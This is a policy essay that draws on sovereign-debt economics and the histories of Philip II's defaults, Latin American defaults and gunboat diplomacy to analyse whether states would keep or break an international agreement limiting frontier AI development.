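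The loss in other fields may not need to be large to deter default. In the example, defaulting and saving brings the country 0.1 a year. If the default also cost it more than 0.1 a year in lost investment, about 1% of what it consumes, it would repay. Bulow and Rogoff accepted that a default might do wider damage, for example by setting off a trade war. They pointed out that the amount a country could borrow would then depend on how much the trade war would cost it. Likewise, if a tarnished image would cost the country little, it could borrow only a little.

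General reputation also requires others to believe that the same trait governs a state's conduct in both fields. If a government broke an AI agreement because it thought its survival was at stake, a trading partner might conclude little about whether it would honor a tariff deal. A government that cheated for a modest commercial advantage would probably damage its reputation more. Past defaults give some evidence of how far distrust spreads.

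### When lenders don't know which government they face

Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, kept reputation within the loan market but made lenders unsure which of two types of government they face. One type cannot default. The other, called "opportunistic" in the version published in 2021, can default at any time, and its only punishment is that lenders then know its type. The government occasionally switches type, and lenders can't see when.

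After a default, the country has no debt and can borrow again immediately, but at a high interest rate. Lenders grow more confident each year the country doesn't default again, because an opportunistic government would probably have defaulted by then. In the economists' worked example, lenders take about 31 years to go from no confidence to complete confidence. During that time the country's debt rises from nothing to 80% of a year's output. The chance of default starts at about 14% a year and eventually falls to 2%. Fewer than one country in ten gets through the 31 years without defaulting again.

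The model explains why lenders would lend to a government they don't fully trust, but not why an opportunistic government would repay. Opportunistic governments never repay on net, because each year they receive slightly more from lenders than they pay, and they default as soon as that stops. The trustworthy governments that come later bear the cost. A better reputation lets the country borrow more on better terms, but it leaves an opportunistic government no better off overall, so that government has no reason to protect the country's reputation.

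Parties to an AI agreement would have similar doubts about each other but fewer ways to deal with them. Lenders can charge 15% interest to a government they doubt and break even on average. A state has only one or two AI rivals, so it can't average out its losses in this way, and a single betrayal could be disastrous. It could begin with loose limits and tighten them as trust grew, but it couldn't wait 31 years.

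Small breaches might be easier to recover from. *Reputation and Partial Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2023) presents a later model in which governments can default on part of their debt. In that model, larger haircuts, the losses creditors take, lead to higher interest rates on future loans. If trust in AI agreements works the same way, a state that slightly exceeds a limit would lose only some of its partners' trust.

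### Which benefits an AI defector could replace

Bulow and Rogoff pointed out several limits to their result. It does not directly apply when a country knows things about its economy that investors don't, although they suspected that something similar would hold. If no foreign asset tracks the country's fortunes closely, a little lending on reputation may still be possible. The limit that matters most for AI is that the result depends on competition between lenders. A defaulter can escape punishment because any other bank can provide what the old one did. If one lender offered something that no other could, the country would have reason to repay up to the cost of switching, though Bulow and Rogoff thought this cost was small for loans.

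For an AI agreement, the cost of switching varies greatly from one benefit to another.

| What cooperation provides | Could a defector replace it? | Does the threat of losing it deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Largely, if its new systems have military uses | Little |
| Economic growth | Largely, if its new systems raise output | Little |
| Safety methods already shared | It still has them | No |
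| Chips, and models run abroad | Only once it finds or builds another supply | For some years |
| The other side's restraint | No, unless it can impose it by force | Yes |

Security and growth are the benefits of an AI agreement most like a loan, because breaking the agreement can help a state replace them. The agreement makes a state safer by stopping its rivals from building systems it can't defend against, but a state that secretly trains a more capable system might be able to use it to defend itself. Similarly, a state whose own AI makes its economy grow faster has less need for a partner's technology. The borrower replaced its loans in the same way, with savings that began with the payment it withheld.

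Sharing technology could help deter a breach if the recipient depends on its partner for continued access. *IAEA Solution* (2022) considers whether rivals in a technology race could copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to seek nuclear weapons. For AI, the deterrent effect would depend heavily on how the technology is shared. A state that receives a copy of a model can keep using it after a breach, but if the model runs on its partner's computers, the partner can cut off access at once. Even then, losing access won't deter a state if the breach gives it a better model of its own.

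The other side's restraint is different because a country cannot buy it from a third country or produce it at home with more computing power. Each country can slow its own laboratories, but it needs the other's cooperation to be safe from the other's mistakes. This restraint is also what the two AI powers most plausibly want from each other. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to discuss their shared worry about losing control of AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development.

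The value of that cooperation depends on whose AI could cause a disaster. In Ikaxas's model of the race, only the winner's AI could, so the threat of a race does little to deter a clear leader.

Suppose instead that any system either side builds has a 5% chance of escaping control, and that an escape would be a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. A state that is certain to win gains 0.5 W by building alone, where W is the value of winning. If its rival responds by building too, the chance that at least one system escapes rises to nearly 10%, and the gain falls to 0.025 W. The rival's threat to build then deters even the leader, provided the rival can carry it out soon enough.

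A breach that replaces some of the lost cooperation lowers V in the compliance condition. If it replaced 30 of the 50 in the earlier example, the chance of detection needed to deter the breach would rise from about 44% to 67%.

A state may also need time to reverse the effects of its own restraint. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. The signatories spent about a decade building warships that complied. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, the others had organized their navies around rules that Japan no longer followed. They could abandon the limits immediately, but replacing their fleets would take longer. A state that had allowed its chip supply or research teams to shrink under an AI agreement would have the same problem.

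### When a shift in power makes a promise incredible

If a state became strong enough, it could force its rival to show restraint and would no longer need an agreement to secure it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the mere prospect of such a shift in power can ruin an agreement between states that would both prefer peace.

In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory. Either can go to war to try to take all of it, but war destroys part of its value. One state is weak now and expects to be strong soon. To avoid an attack while it is weak, it promises its rival a generous share in later years. But once it is strong, it could get more by fighting than by keeping the promise, so it will demand better terms. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now. The rising state can't bind itself to its promise, though both states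 would be better off if it could.

The promise fails if power shifts in a single step by more than the two states save by avoiding war. In Powell's simplest case, with patient states, the condition is Δ × (1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys.

| Share that war destroys | Promises fail if the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than |
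|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points, which is impossible |

The condition applies to each step separately, so speed matters as much as size. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, a sudden jump of 30 points breaks the agreement, but six yearly steps of 5 points do not, because the states can adjust the terms a little each year.

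How much a war would destroy matters just as much. War between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half of what they are fighting over, and in this model no shift in the odds would then make war worthwhile. An AI lead would therefore make war worthwhile only if it also made war much less destructive for the leader, for instance by enabling it to disable its rival's nuclear forces. But a cyberattack on a rival's data centers destroys far less than a war, so even a small shift in power could make such an attack worthwhile if it can prevent the shift.

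Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that this account of war is incomplete because it doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem of broken promises. The objection applies strongly to sabotage. A rival can rebuild its wrecked data centers, and it will be even less willing to trust an agreement afterward.

Powell's analysis of disputed territory also bears on where to set a limit on AI. If each piece of land adds a little to its owner's power, the weaker state can keep making small concessions without either side going to war. But if one piece contains a mountain pass that gives its owner a sudden advantage, bargaining can break down over it. AI might have a similar threshold, perhaps when systems can do most AI research themselves. If so, a training run slightly over the limit would matter little if the limit was far below the threshold, but a great deal if the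 limit was just below it.

A debt default almost never shifts power in this way. In the example, the country kept 2.1, about 1% of its wealth. Its lenders lost money, but their governments kept their armies, courts and markets, and the country would still want to trade with them. Monteiro and Debs (2018) call economic shifts that are both large and rapid "exceedingly rare" in *An Economic Theory of War*.

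An AI lead might be an exception because it could have direct military uses and could also grow by itself, if the leading systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. Such a lead would remove most of the value of the bracket in the compliance condition just when the other side tried to use it against the defaulter.

### How durable AI leads have been

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach 9 months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) cited estimates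 of 6 to 12 months and put China's production of AI computing power at about 4% of America's.

The lead looks much smaller when measured by performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had it at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. These figures may come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. They can also be consistent with a lag of several months, because a model can be half a year behind and still score only a few percent lower.

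Capabilities also spread quickly. Since January 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Nor can the United States easily secure a lead by beating one Chinese company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counted three American frontier champions and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

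There is little sign so far that a lead in AI compounds. The frontier has advanced at a constant 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. If leading systems were greatly speeding up the development of their successors, progress should be accelerating. But test scores are a poor measure of power, and a system could cross a militarily important threshold without a visible jump in its score.

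On this evidence, the American lead has lasted for years but has not amounted to a power shift in Powell's sense, and the United States still has reasons to negotiate with China. But a lead of a few months would be enough for such a shift if the leader could use that time to do something decisive.

A lead gained by cheating might also last longer than these public ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts thought this only partly explained the companies' progress. Rivals can copy a model they can query or download. They would learn much less from a secret project, at least until spies or defectors revealed how it worked.

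According to Mahmood, American policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will accept a deal soon to avoid a worse one later. He also argued that past arms control agreements were made either between equals or because one side had decided it could not win. A two-year lead might persuade China to negotiate, but it would make an American promise harder to believe, because the United States would have less to lose by breaking it. On Powell's reasoning, equality isn't strictly necessary, because a promise fails when power can shift greatly before the other side can respond. Limits well below any dangerous threshold, with inspections every few weeks, could keep such shifts small even between unequal states.

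## What happened to the reputations of governments that defaulted

If Bulow and Rogoff are right, a government that defaults has little to fear from a bad reputation among lenders. Governments have defaulted often enough for economists to test this by measuring how long lenders waited before lending to them again and how much interest they then charged.

### Philip II and his bankers

Philip II ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598 and stopped paying his bankers four times, in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. They kept lending to him anyway. He was at war for nearly his whole reign, and American silver brought in 40% of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others, so he often had to borrow to pay his armies.

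Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, studied 438 short-term loan contracts that Philip II of Spain signed between 1566 and 1600. About two-thirds of the money came from Genoese banking families. Philip's last two defaults were on short-term loans like these. He kept paying his long-term bonds, except those that bankers held as collateral.

| | Default of 1575 | Default of 1596 |
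|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt affected | 1.9 times yearly revenue | 0.6 times yearly revenue |
| Time until settlement | About two years | Under a year |
| Average share that bankers recovered | 62% | 80% |

In the 1577 settlement, bankers recovered 42% of unsecured loans and up to 70% of secured ones. They also agreed to lend the king another five million ducats.

During both standoffs, the king's officials tried to split the lenders by offering to treat a banker's old loans favorably in return for a new one. Several large bankers negotiated, but none reached a deal, and no new lender took their place. Drelichman and Voth think this was because the Genoese lent in overlapping groups, married into one another's families and held collateral for one another's loans. When two bankers lent the king 80,000 ducats in 1569, for example, half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese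 bankers. If the two had later made a separate deal with the king, the six could have kept that money.

The Fuggers, a German banking family, were outside this network. Philip exempted them from the 1575 default because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders. When their agent in Spain proposed a new loan, Hans Fugger warned his brother that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then default on them as well. The family moved the king's money but lent him nothing until 1580. Drelichman and Voth see this as an example of Kletzer and Wright's "cheat the cheater".

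Philip also could not escape his lenders the way Bulow and Rogoff described, by saving instead of borrowing, because his bankers could default on him too. In 1567, one of them accepted a deposit of 300,000 ducats in Milan and failed to return it.

Bankers profited from lending to the king despite his defaults. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *Serial defaults, serial profits*, estimated that short-term loans earned an average of 15.5% a year after accounting for the settlements, compared with about 7% on his long-term bonds. The loans would still have earned 7% if he had repaid nothing after the 1575 and 1596 defaults. On these estimates, only five of the 60 families that risked their own money lost any, and none of the five was among the largest lenders. The defaults did not make later loans more expensive, which suggests that bankers had allowed for bad years from the start.

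Another account of the 1575 default gives the bankers' boycott a smaller role. According to *Philip II against the Cortes and the Credit Freeze of 1575-1577* (2016), the king defaulted to pressure the cities represented in Castile's parliament, the Cortes. The cities paid a fixed sum in taxes, which limited how many long-term bonds he could issue. The default froze credit across Castile, trade fairs stopped, banks failed, and the king got the limit lifted. If this account is right, the standoff may have lasted two years because the cities held out, which would make it weaker evidence of how much the boycott hurt him.

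The boycott held because Philip would soon need more money and his few lenders depended on one another. The companies in the advanced chip supply chain also depend on one another for parts and equipment, so one that broke an embargo against an AI defector could lose its own suppliers. However, the defector might eventually learn to make comparable chips, whereas Philip had no way to replace his bankers.

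### Three waves of default

Later defaulters often waited much longer than Philip for new loans, though not always because of what they had done.

In the early 1820s, the newly independent governments of Latin America borrowed heavily in London. By the end of the decade, all of them except Brazil had stopped paying. Many then went without foreign loans for decades. Lending to the region revived only after governments had settled with their creditors, typically by turning years of unpaid interest into new bonds. Buenos Aires did not settle until 1857. Brazil could still borrow in 1829, but on very poor terms, so a clean record did not fully protect it from its neighbors' defaults.

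The Great Depression brought another wave of defaults, in Europe as well as Latin America. After the Second World War, the defaulters could not borrow from private lenders abroad, but until the mid-1960s hardly any other developing country could either. Argentina had tried hard to keep paying in the 1930s and still found the market closed, according to *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, a 2009 research survey by Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer. By the time lending revived, the old defaults hardly mattered. One study in the survey found that countries that defaulted in the 1930s paid about a quarter of a percentage point more interest than others between 1968 and 1981. Other studies found no effect from defaults that old.

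The governments that defaulted in the 1980s spent about eight years on average negotiating with their banks, though most received some new loans during that time. Many disputes ended with Brady deals, which replaced defaulted bank loans with bonds and cost the banks about 45% of what they were owed. Almost all the defaulters regained access to foreign credit in the 1990s.

Panizza and colleagues report two measures of how long governments waited after a default had ended.

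| Period | Years until a new foreign loan or bond | Years until new money exceeded repayments |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | About 4 | 5.5 |
| 1990s | 0 to 2 | 4.1 |
| 2000s | 0 to 2 | 2.5 |

The first measure leaves out a few countries, mostly in Africa, that never regained access to credit markets. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Sandleris 2016) gives an average of four and a half years from default to regained access for 1980–2000.

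Panizza and colleagues concluded that the state of world credit markets affects a government's ability to borrow much more than its repayment record does. Exclusion from those markets is therefore an unreliable punishment for default. Lenders will lend again to nearly everyone when money is plentiful, and even governments that paid their debts struggle to borrow when it is scarce. An AI agreement could have a similar problem if relations between the powers were bad for other reasons, because a state that had kept its word might get no more cooperation than one that had cheated.

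### How much more defaulters pay

Defaulters that return to the market pay more to borrow at first. Panizza and colleagues cite a study of 31 emerging economies between 1997 and 2004, in which spreads were 4 percentage points higher in the first year after a default than in calm periods, and 2.5 points higher in the second. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. After defaults between 1880 and 1914, spreads rose by about 0.9 points, but this increase also soon disappeared.

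Panizza and colleagues found limited support for the idea that governments repay for fear of losing access to credit. They cite a model in which the only cost of default is permanent exclusion from credit. Even with that penalty, which is harsher than the temporary exclusion real governments face, governments in the model can carry at most about a tenth of the debt that real ones do. They found more support for the idea that governments repay because of the harm a default does at home.

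Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that earlier studies had missed part of the punishment because they treated a government that paid three months late the same as one that wiped out most of its debt. They therefore estimated the haircut, or the share of value creditors lost, in every debt restructuring with foreign banks and bondholders from 1970 to 2010, 180 cases in 68 countries. They compared the value of the old debt with that of what creditors received for it, using the interest rate the country faced just after the deal to value both. If the old bonds were worth 80 and the new ones 50, the haircut was 37.5%. The average across all cases was 37%, but a quarter of haircuts were below 23% and another quarter were above 53%.

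When Cruces and Trebesch recorded only whether a country had defaulted, they got the usual result, with higher spreads for two years and no clear effect after that. When they used the size of the haircut instead, the effect lasted longer. A country that had imposed a 40% haircut paid about 2.7 percentage points more in the first year and still paid about 1.3 points more in the fourth and fifth.

Large haircuts also led to longer exclusion. Governments that imposed haircuts below 30% waited an average of 2.3 years to borrow abroad again, while those that imposed larger ones waited 6.1 years. More than half of the governments that imposed haircuts above 60% were still shut out ten years later.

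Some of this may not be punishment, because countries that impose very large losses tend to be in deep trouble, and lenders might avoid them whatever their history. Cruces and Trebesch still found the link after controlling for credit ratings, debt levels, political risk and other factors, but such controls can't capture everything lenders know about a country.

Even if all of the extra interest is punishment, it is small compared with what a defaulter keeps. Suppose a government owes 100 and imposes a 40% haircut, so it keeps 40 and still owes 60. If it paid the first-year penalty of 2.7 percentage points on all 60 for seven years, the extra interest would be about 11. Exclusion adds to the cost, but a government that cared only about its terms with lenders could still gain by defaulting.

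Lenders have also made money overall. Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch collected the prices of foreign government bonds back to 1815 for *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*. The bonds returned an average of 6.8% a year after inflation, according to a summary by AIER, an American economic research institute. That was about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds, even after losses from defaults. Like Philip's bankers, investors charged enough in ordinary years to cover their losses in bad ones, so they had little reason to hold past defaults against a government.

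These studies probably understate how much a bad reputation can hurt a government, because they can only measure the harm to governments that chose to default. A government that expected to suffer badly would have tried harder to pay, and so would have been less likely to default.

### What lenders learn from a default

The political scientist Michael Tomz argued in his 2007 book *Reputation and International Cooperation* that investors closely watch how governments behave and charge them accordingly. In his account, some governments repay in good times and bad, others repay only in good times, and a few are unreliable even then. Lenders don't know at first which kind they are dealing with. Tomz found that lenders charged new borrowers more than those with long records of repayment, and that the difference shrank as the new borrowers kept repaying.

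A default in a boom damages lenders' trust in a government far more than a default in a slump. If lenders already think that a government pays only in good times, they learn little from a default in a slump and have no reason to charge it much more afterward. A government that pays through a slump shows that it is more reliable than lenders had supposed. Argentina did this in the 1930s, and Panizza and colleagues note that it may have been rewarded just before the Second World War, when it could borrow while the defaulters could not.

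Drelichman and Voth thought Philip II's defaults were forgivable, because each came after several years of unusually low revenue and he settled once his income recovered. They also report Tomz's finding that governments in the 1930s kept paying their debts mainly to protect their future credit, rather than from fear of gunboats or trade embargoes.

Tomz can be right, and so can Panizza and colleagues, because they asked different questions. Tomz asked whether lenders respond to a government's conduct, and they do. Panizza and colleagues asked whether the resulting penalty is large enough to explain why governments repay, and for most defaults it seems not to be. Most defaults happen in bad times, when lenders learn least from them, so the average penalty is small even though lenders are watching carefully. An unprovoked default in a good year could bring a much larger penalty, which may be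 why such defaults are rarer.

If a state broke an AI agreement, its partners would also consider the circumstances. Suppose it exceeded its cap on training runs soon after discovering that a rival had exceeded its own. Its other partners would learn mainly that it responds to cheating, which they probably expected. If it exceeded the cap while everyone else was complying, they would learn that it cheats when it sees an advantage, and they would have to assume that it would do so again.

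### Whether distrust spreads to other fields

A state might hesitate to break an AI agreement if doing so would also make it less trusted in trade or defense, even if its partners in the agreement soon forgave it. International lawyers disagree about how far distrust spreads from one area to others.

Andrew Guzman gave reputation a central place in his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, alongside reciprocity and retaliation. He argued that when a state breaks one agreement, others learn something about how it treats its promises in general. A government that cares little about the future, for example, is likely to be unreliable in more than one field. Guzman accepted that a breach is weaker evidence about how a state will treat unrelated agreements than about how it will treat similar ones.

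George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has many reputations rather than one. In their view, when a state breaks an agreement, others come to doubt only those of its agreements that become hard to keep for the same reasons and that it values no more than the one it broke. If a government breaks a fishing treaty during a recession, others may doubt that it will honor environmental rules that lead to job losses, but they have little reason to doubt its commitment to a military alliance on which its survival depends.

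By this reasoning, breaking an AI agreement would damage trust in a government's lesser promises more than breaking those promises would damage trust in its commitment to an AI agreement. States would probably value an agreement on frontier AI very highly, so a government that broke one would also be doubted on less valued promises that were similarly hard to keep, such as limits on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. But keeping those promises, or promises on tariffs, would do little to show that it would keep an AI agreement when the stakes were much higher.

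Rachel Brewster argued in 2009 that a breach may damage a state's reputation, but the government that chose to commit it may be out of office before the damage is felt. Other states also have to decide whether a breach reflects on the state or on a particular leader. If they blame the leader, the next one can start afresh, and the state loses little. A good reputation that other states attribute to a leader is also lost when that leader goes, so partners in an AI agreement could not rely on a state's record for long after a change of government.

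Evidence from debt mostly favors the view that reputations are separate. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found that governments did not tend to stop paying lenders and seize foreign companies at around the same time, as they would if untrustworthy governments were untrustworthy in everything. Most seizures since the Second World War took place in the 1970s, before the debt crisis of the 1980s. Panizza and colleagues pointed out that distrust might still spread a little, because a government that has just defaulted may take special care to reassure foreign companies.

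One study found that foreign companies invest less in a country after it defaults, but the fall was concentrated among companies from the countries that had lent the money. If the default had made the government seem less trustworthy in general, companies from everywhere should have invested less.

The war debts of the 1930s are a more telling case for AI, because both sides were governments. In 1934, all of the main European debtors except Finland defaulted on their debts to the United States and Britain from the First World War and its aftermath (Mitchener and Trebesch 2021, *Sovereign Debt in the 21st Century*). Britain itself stopped paying the United States that year. Congress barred Americans from lending to governments that were behind on such debts. Yet by 1941 the United States was supplying Britain with weapons under the Lend-Lease program, largely without expecting payment. The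 United States cared much less about Britain's record as a debtor than about the danger of a German victory.

Brazil offers the best evidence on the other side. In 2002 investors feared what Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva would do about property rights and business if he won the presidency. Between January and the October election, the stock market lost a third of its value, and the spread on Brazil's debt rose above 20 percentage points. Once in office, Lula made painful budget cuts to keep paying foreign creditors. Sandleris argues that this was partly a signal to investors of all kinds about how he would govern, and that a default would have done wide damage. Investors could draw conclusions about his other policies from how he treated creditors because nobody yet knew what sort of president he would be. Other countries might learn as much about a new government from its first response to an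 AI agreement it had inherited.

### What a state that broke an AI agreement could expect

A government planning to break an AI agreement could take some encouragement from this history. Most defaulters regained access to credit within a few years, and few seem to have lost much trust in other fields. If AI partners were equally forgiving, the value of future cooperation (V) would be much smaller than if exclusion were permanent.

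In Cruces and Trebesch's data, the median wait before a government could borrow abroad again was three years. At the earlier discount factor of 0.95, a government excluded from cooperation on AI for three years loses benefits with a present value of 2.7 years of cooperation, compared with 19 years if it is excluded forever. In the earlier example, V was 50 under permanent exclusion, and a three-year exclusion would reduce it to about 7. The chance of detection needed to deter a violation that gains 40 would then rise from 44% to 85%.

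That calculation assumes the same deal is still available three years later, as it usually is for a borrower. A loan in 2005 did much the same for a government as a loan in 2002. But three years after an AI agreement collapsed, both sides might have systems far beyond the old limits and be unwilling to give them up. The other side could completely forgive the state that broke the agreement and still never return to restraint, which makes V larger than the debt record implies.

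An AI agreement might survive a small breach, just as Philip's bankers lent to him again after he defaulted. The partner could insist on more frequent inspections or a lower cap for the offender. The terms could be harsher after a larger breach, much as lenders charge more after a default that caused them larger losses.

Defaulters also had to settle with their lenders before they could borrow again. Philip II of Spain gave his bankers long-term bonds for 62% of what he owed them. A state that had trained a forbidden model could not fully make amends by deleting it in front of inspectors, because its engineers would still know how to build another.

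## Sanctions by creditors and by parties to an AI agreement

Lenders who cannot rely on a defaulting country's need for new loans can try to hurt it in other ways, such as seizing its exports or cutting off its importers' short-term credit. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) works out how much such a threat is worth to lenders when carrying it out would hurt both sides.

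### What a threat is worth in bargaining

The country in this model exports goods that are worth more abroad than at home. If it defaults without reaching a deal, its creditors pursue its shipments through foreign courts. The creditors get part of what the country loses, and the rest is spent on lawyers and roundabout shipping routes. Both sides can do better by agreeing on a payment in exchange for the creditors leaving the country's trade alone.

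The country and the banks take turns making offers, and each accepts an offer that is at least as good as what it could get by waiting. Waiting hurts both sides because the goods they are bargaining over spoil in port. The country's leaders also want the money soon, and the banks could be earning interest elsewhere. The side that loses less by waiting gets the larger share.

Suppose a country's exports for a year would fetch 100 abroad but are worth only 20 at home. The goods lose 20% of their value per year in storage, the country's leaders discount the future at 10% a year, and the banks discount it at 5%. Waiting therefore costs the country 30% a year and the banks 25%. If the two sides exchange offers quickly, the banks get 30/(30 + 25) of the 100, or about 55, and the country keeps about 45.

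Two limits can reduce the banks' share. The banks can't get more than the harm they could do, because if they demanded more, the country would ship its goods and accept the losses. They also can't get more than the country gains from trade, because it would then use the goods at home.

| Value of the exports at home | Harm creditors could do | What creditors get |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 55 |
| 20 | 70 | 55 |
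| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 50 | 30 |

Creditors who can destroy 90 get no more than those who can destroy 70, because they can't seize anything until the country ships it, and the country can hold out for a deal before shipping. In a 1986 version of the paper, Bulow and Rogoff wrote that being able to threaten "more draconian penalties" may not benefit lenders at all.

Real threats were probably closer to the third row. Peruvian officials estimated that getting around trade sanctions after a total default would cost their country 10% to 15% of the value of its trade. When the threatened loss is that small, creditors can obtain payments equal to all of it. If they can get 10 a year indefinitely and the interest rate is 5%, they can safely lend 200. Bulow and Rogoff calculated that for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in 1984, losing 9% of the value of their trade would have cost more than paying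 5% of their foreign debt each year. Corazon Aquino, then president of the Philippines, said in 1987 that the threat of losing trade credit had forced her government to sign a debt agreement.

The threat is credible only if creditors gain by carrying it out. If trying to seize the country's cargoes cost them more than it brought in, they would not do it, and the country would pay them nothing. The country's trading partners would also lose business if its trade stopped, so the banks and the country can sometimes get Western taxpayers to contribute to a settlement.

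A state that expects to negotiate its way out of a sanction will count the cost of the settlement, rather than the full sanction, when deciding whether to break an AI agreement. In the running example, where a breach gains 40 and has an expected cost of 45, sanctions (S) are 20 of the 90 at stake. If the state expects to settle for 10, the expected cost falls to 40, which equals the gain, so the state no longer has a reason to prefer compliance.

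A state that has broken an AI agreement may also be in a stronger bargaining position than a debtor, because it can keep training its models during negotiations, while a debtor's goods spoil. If the state lost only 5% a year by waiting, instead of 30%, the other side's share of the 100 would fall from 55 to about 17. An AI agreement could counter this by requiring a state under suspicion to stop the disputed training run while talks continue, or by allowing sanctions to begin before the talks do.

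A state can prepare for such a standoff in advance. Kohlscheen and O'Connell, in *A Sovereign Debt Model with Trade Credit and Reserves*, showed that foreign reserves improve a debtor's bargaining position as long as creditors can't seize them all. A stockpile of advanced chips would similarly strengthen a state planning to break an AI agreement, so inspectors would have reason to count chips as well as training runs. *Trade Dependency, Bargaining and External Debt* (1988) considers the opposite case, a country that can't easily replace foreign products. Such a country has to pay its creditors more, which makes them more willing to lend to it. By the same logic, a state that depended on imported chips would be easier to trust with an AI agreement, though few governments would choose to be dependent in order to be trusted.

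### Whether gunboats collected debts

Creditors once had harsher threats than lawsuits. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, studied the period from 1870 to 1913, when foreign powers sometimes sent warships to defaulting countries or took control of their public finances. After such a "supersanction", a country managed its budget better and spent no additional time in default, and the risk of default on its new bonds fell sharply. In an earlier paper, the same economists studied Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 announcement that the United States would police the conduct of its Latin American neighbors. The average price of bonds from countries in the American sphere of influence rose 74% after the United States showed that it would act on the announcement.

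Coercion may therefore have worked where powerful states used it. But Tomz found that creditors hardly ever used military threats or trade sanctions to make borrowers pay, which suggests that most governments had little reason to expect warships when they decided whether to repay. If force had made lending safe, investors would have avoided countries that their governments couldn't coerce, and debtors would have paid militarily strong creditors more reliably than weak ones. Tomz found neither pattern.

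The two sides disagree most about Venezuela. In December 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports, seized its navy's ships and shelled its coastal forts. Venezuela had stopped paying its foreign bonds, so the blockade became the standard example of a war for bondholders. But the three powers were also demanding compensation for property their citizens had lost in Venezuela's civil wars and for British ships that Venezuela had seized. Tomz argues that these injuries, not the default, caused the intervention.

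The blockade led Venezuela to agree, in February 1903, to set aside 30% of the customs revenue from its two main ports for foreigners' claims. The following year, an international tribunal in The Hague ruled that the three blockading powers should be paid before countries that had waited peacefully. Venezuela's bondholders got a settlement only in 1905. The episode is good evidence that force could extract payment from a weak state, but it does little to show that a default was likely to lead to the use of force.

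The ruling also rewarded countries for using force, which alarmed other debtors. Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, had already argued during the blockade that no state should collect debts by military means. Hinrichsen's *When Nations Can't Default* describes how the Hague Convention of 1907 took up this idea, although it still allowed force against a debtor that refused arbitration. Neither the United States nor China could attack the other with as little fear of the consequences as Britain had when it shelled Venezuela's forts.

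Suppliers can sometimes enforce a debt without military force by cutting off trade credit. Gun contractors did this to the Confederacy during the American Civil War when it fell behind on its payments. The Confederacy sold cotton bonds in England, largely to settle these debts, and kept paying interest until March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. In *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, Weidenmier (2004) concluded that trade sanctions can make a debtor pay but can support only a small amount of lending. The bonds covered less than 2% of the Confederacy's spending.

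The contractors' threat worked because the Confederacy urgently needed a steady supply of weapons, and because the contractors lost little by refusing credit to a customer who didn't pay. Advanced AI chips are just as hard to do without, but a state that breaks an AI agreement will usually still pay for its chips, so chipmakers would lose revenue by refusing to sell to it.

### Whether defaulters lose trade

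Trade falls after a default. In *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts*, Rose used fifty years of data on more than 200 trading partners to compare each pair's trade with what one would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other factors. After a debtor renegotiated its debts to other governments, trade between the debtor and its creditors fell by about 8% a year, and the effect lasted around 15 years.

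Rose considered whether trade falls because creditors are punishing the debtor or because banks stop financing trade. If creditors were punishing the debtor, its trade with them should fall more than its trade with other countries. Martinez and Sandleris tested this and found that defaulters' trade fell more with countries that had lent them nothing than with their creditors. Another study found that defaulters' exports to their creditors rose after a debt restructuring.

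The evidence on trade finance is mixed. Exporters that rely heavily on outside credit suffer most after a default, which fits Rose's second explanation, but credit shrinks too briefly to account for the whole fall in trade. A country in default is often also in a deep economic crisis, and would buy less from everyone even if it had not defaulted. Most of the lost trade is therefore probably harm at home (H) in the compliance condition, rather than a sanction (S).

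None of this proves that sanctions have no effect. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the threat makes the debtor settle without creditors having to carry it out, so a historian would find plenty of repayment and almost no punishment. Bulow and Rogoff also pointed out that Bolivia and Peru lost much of their short-term trade credit when they confronted their creditors in the 1980s. Tomz's findings on who lent to whom are harder to reconcile with their theory, because even an unused threat should have affected where investors put their money.

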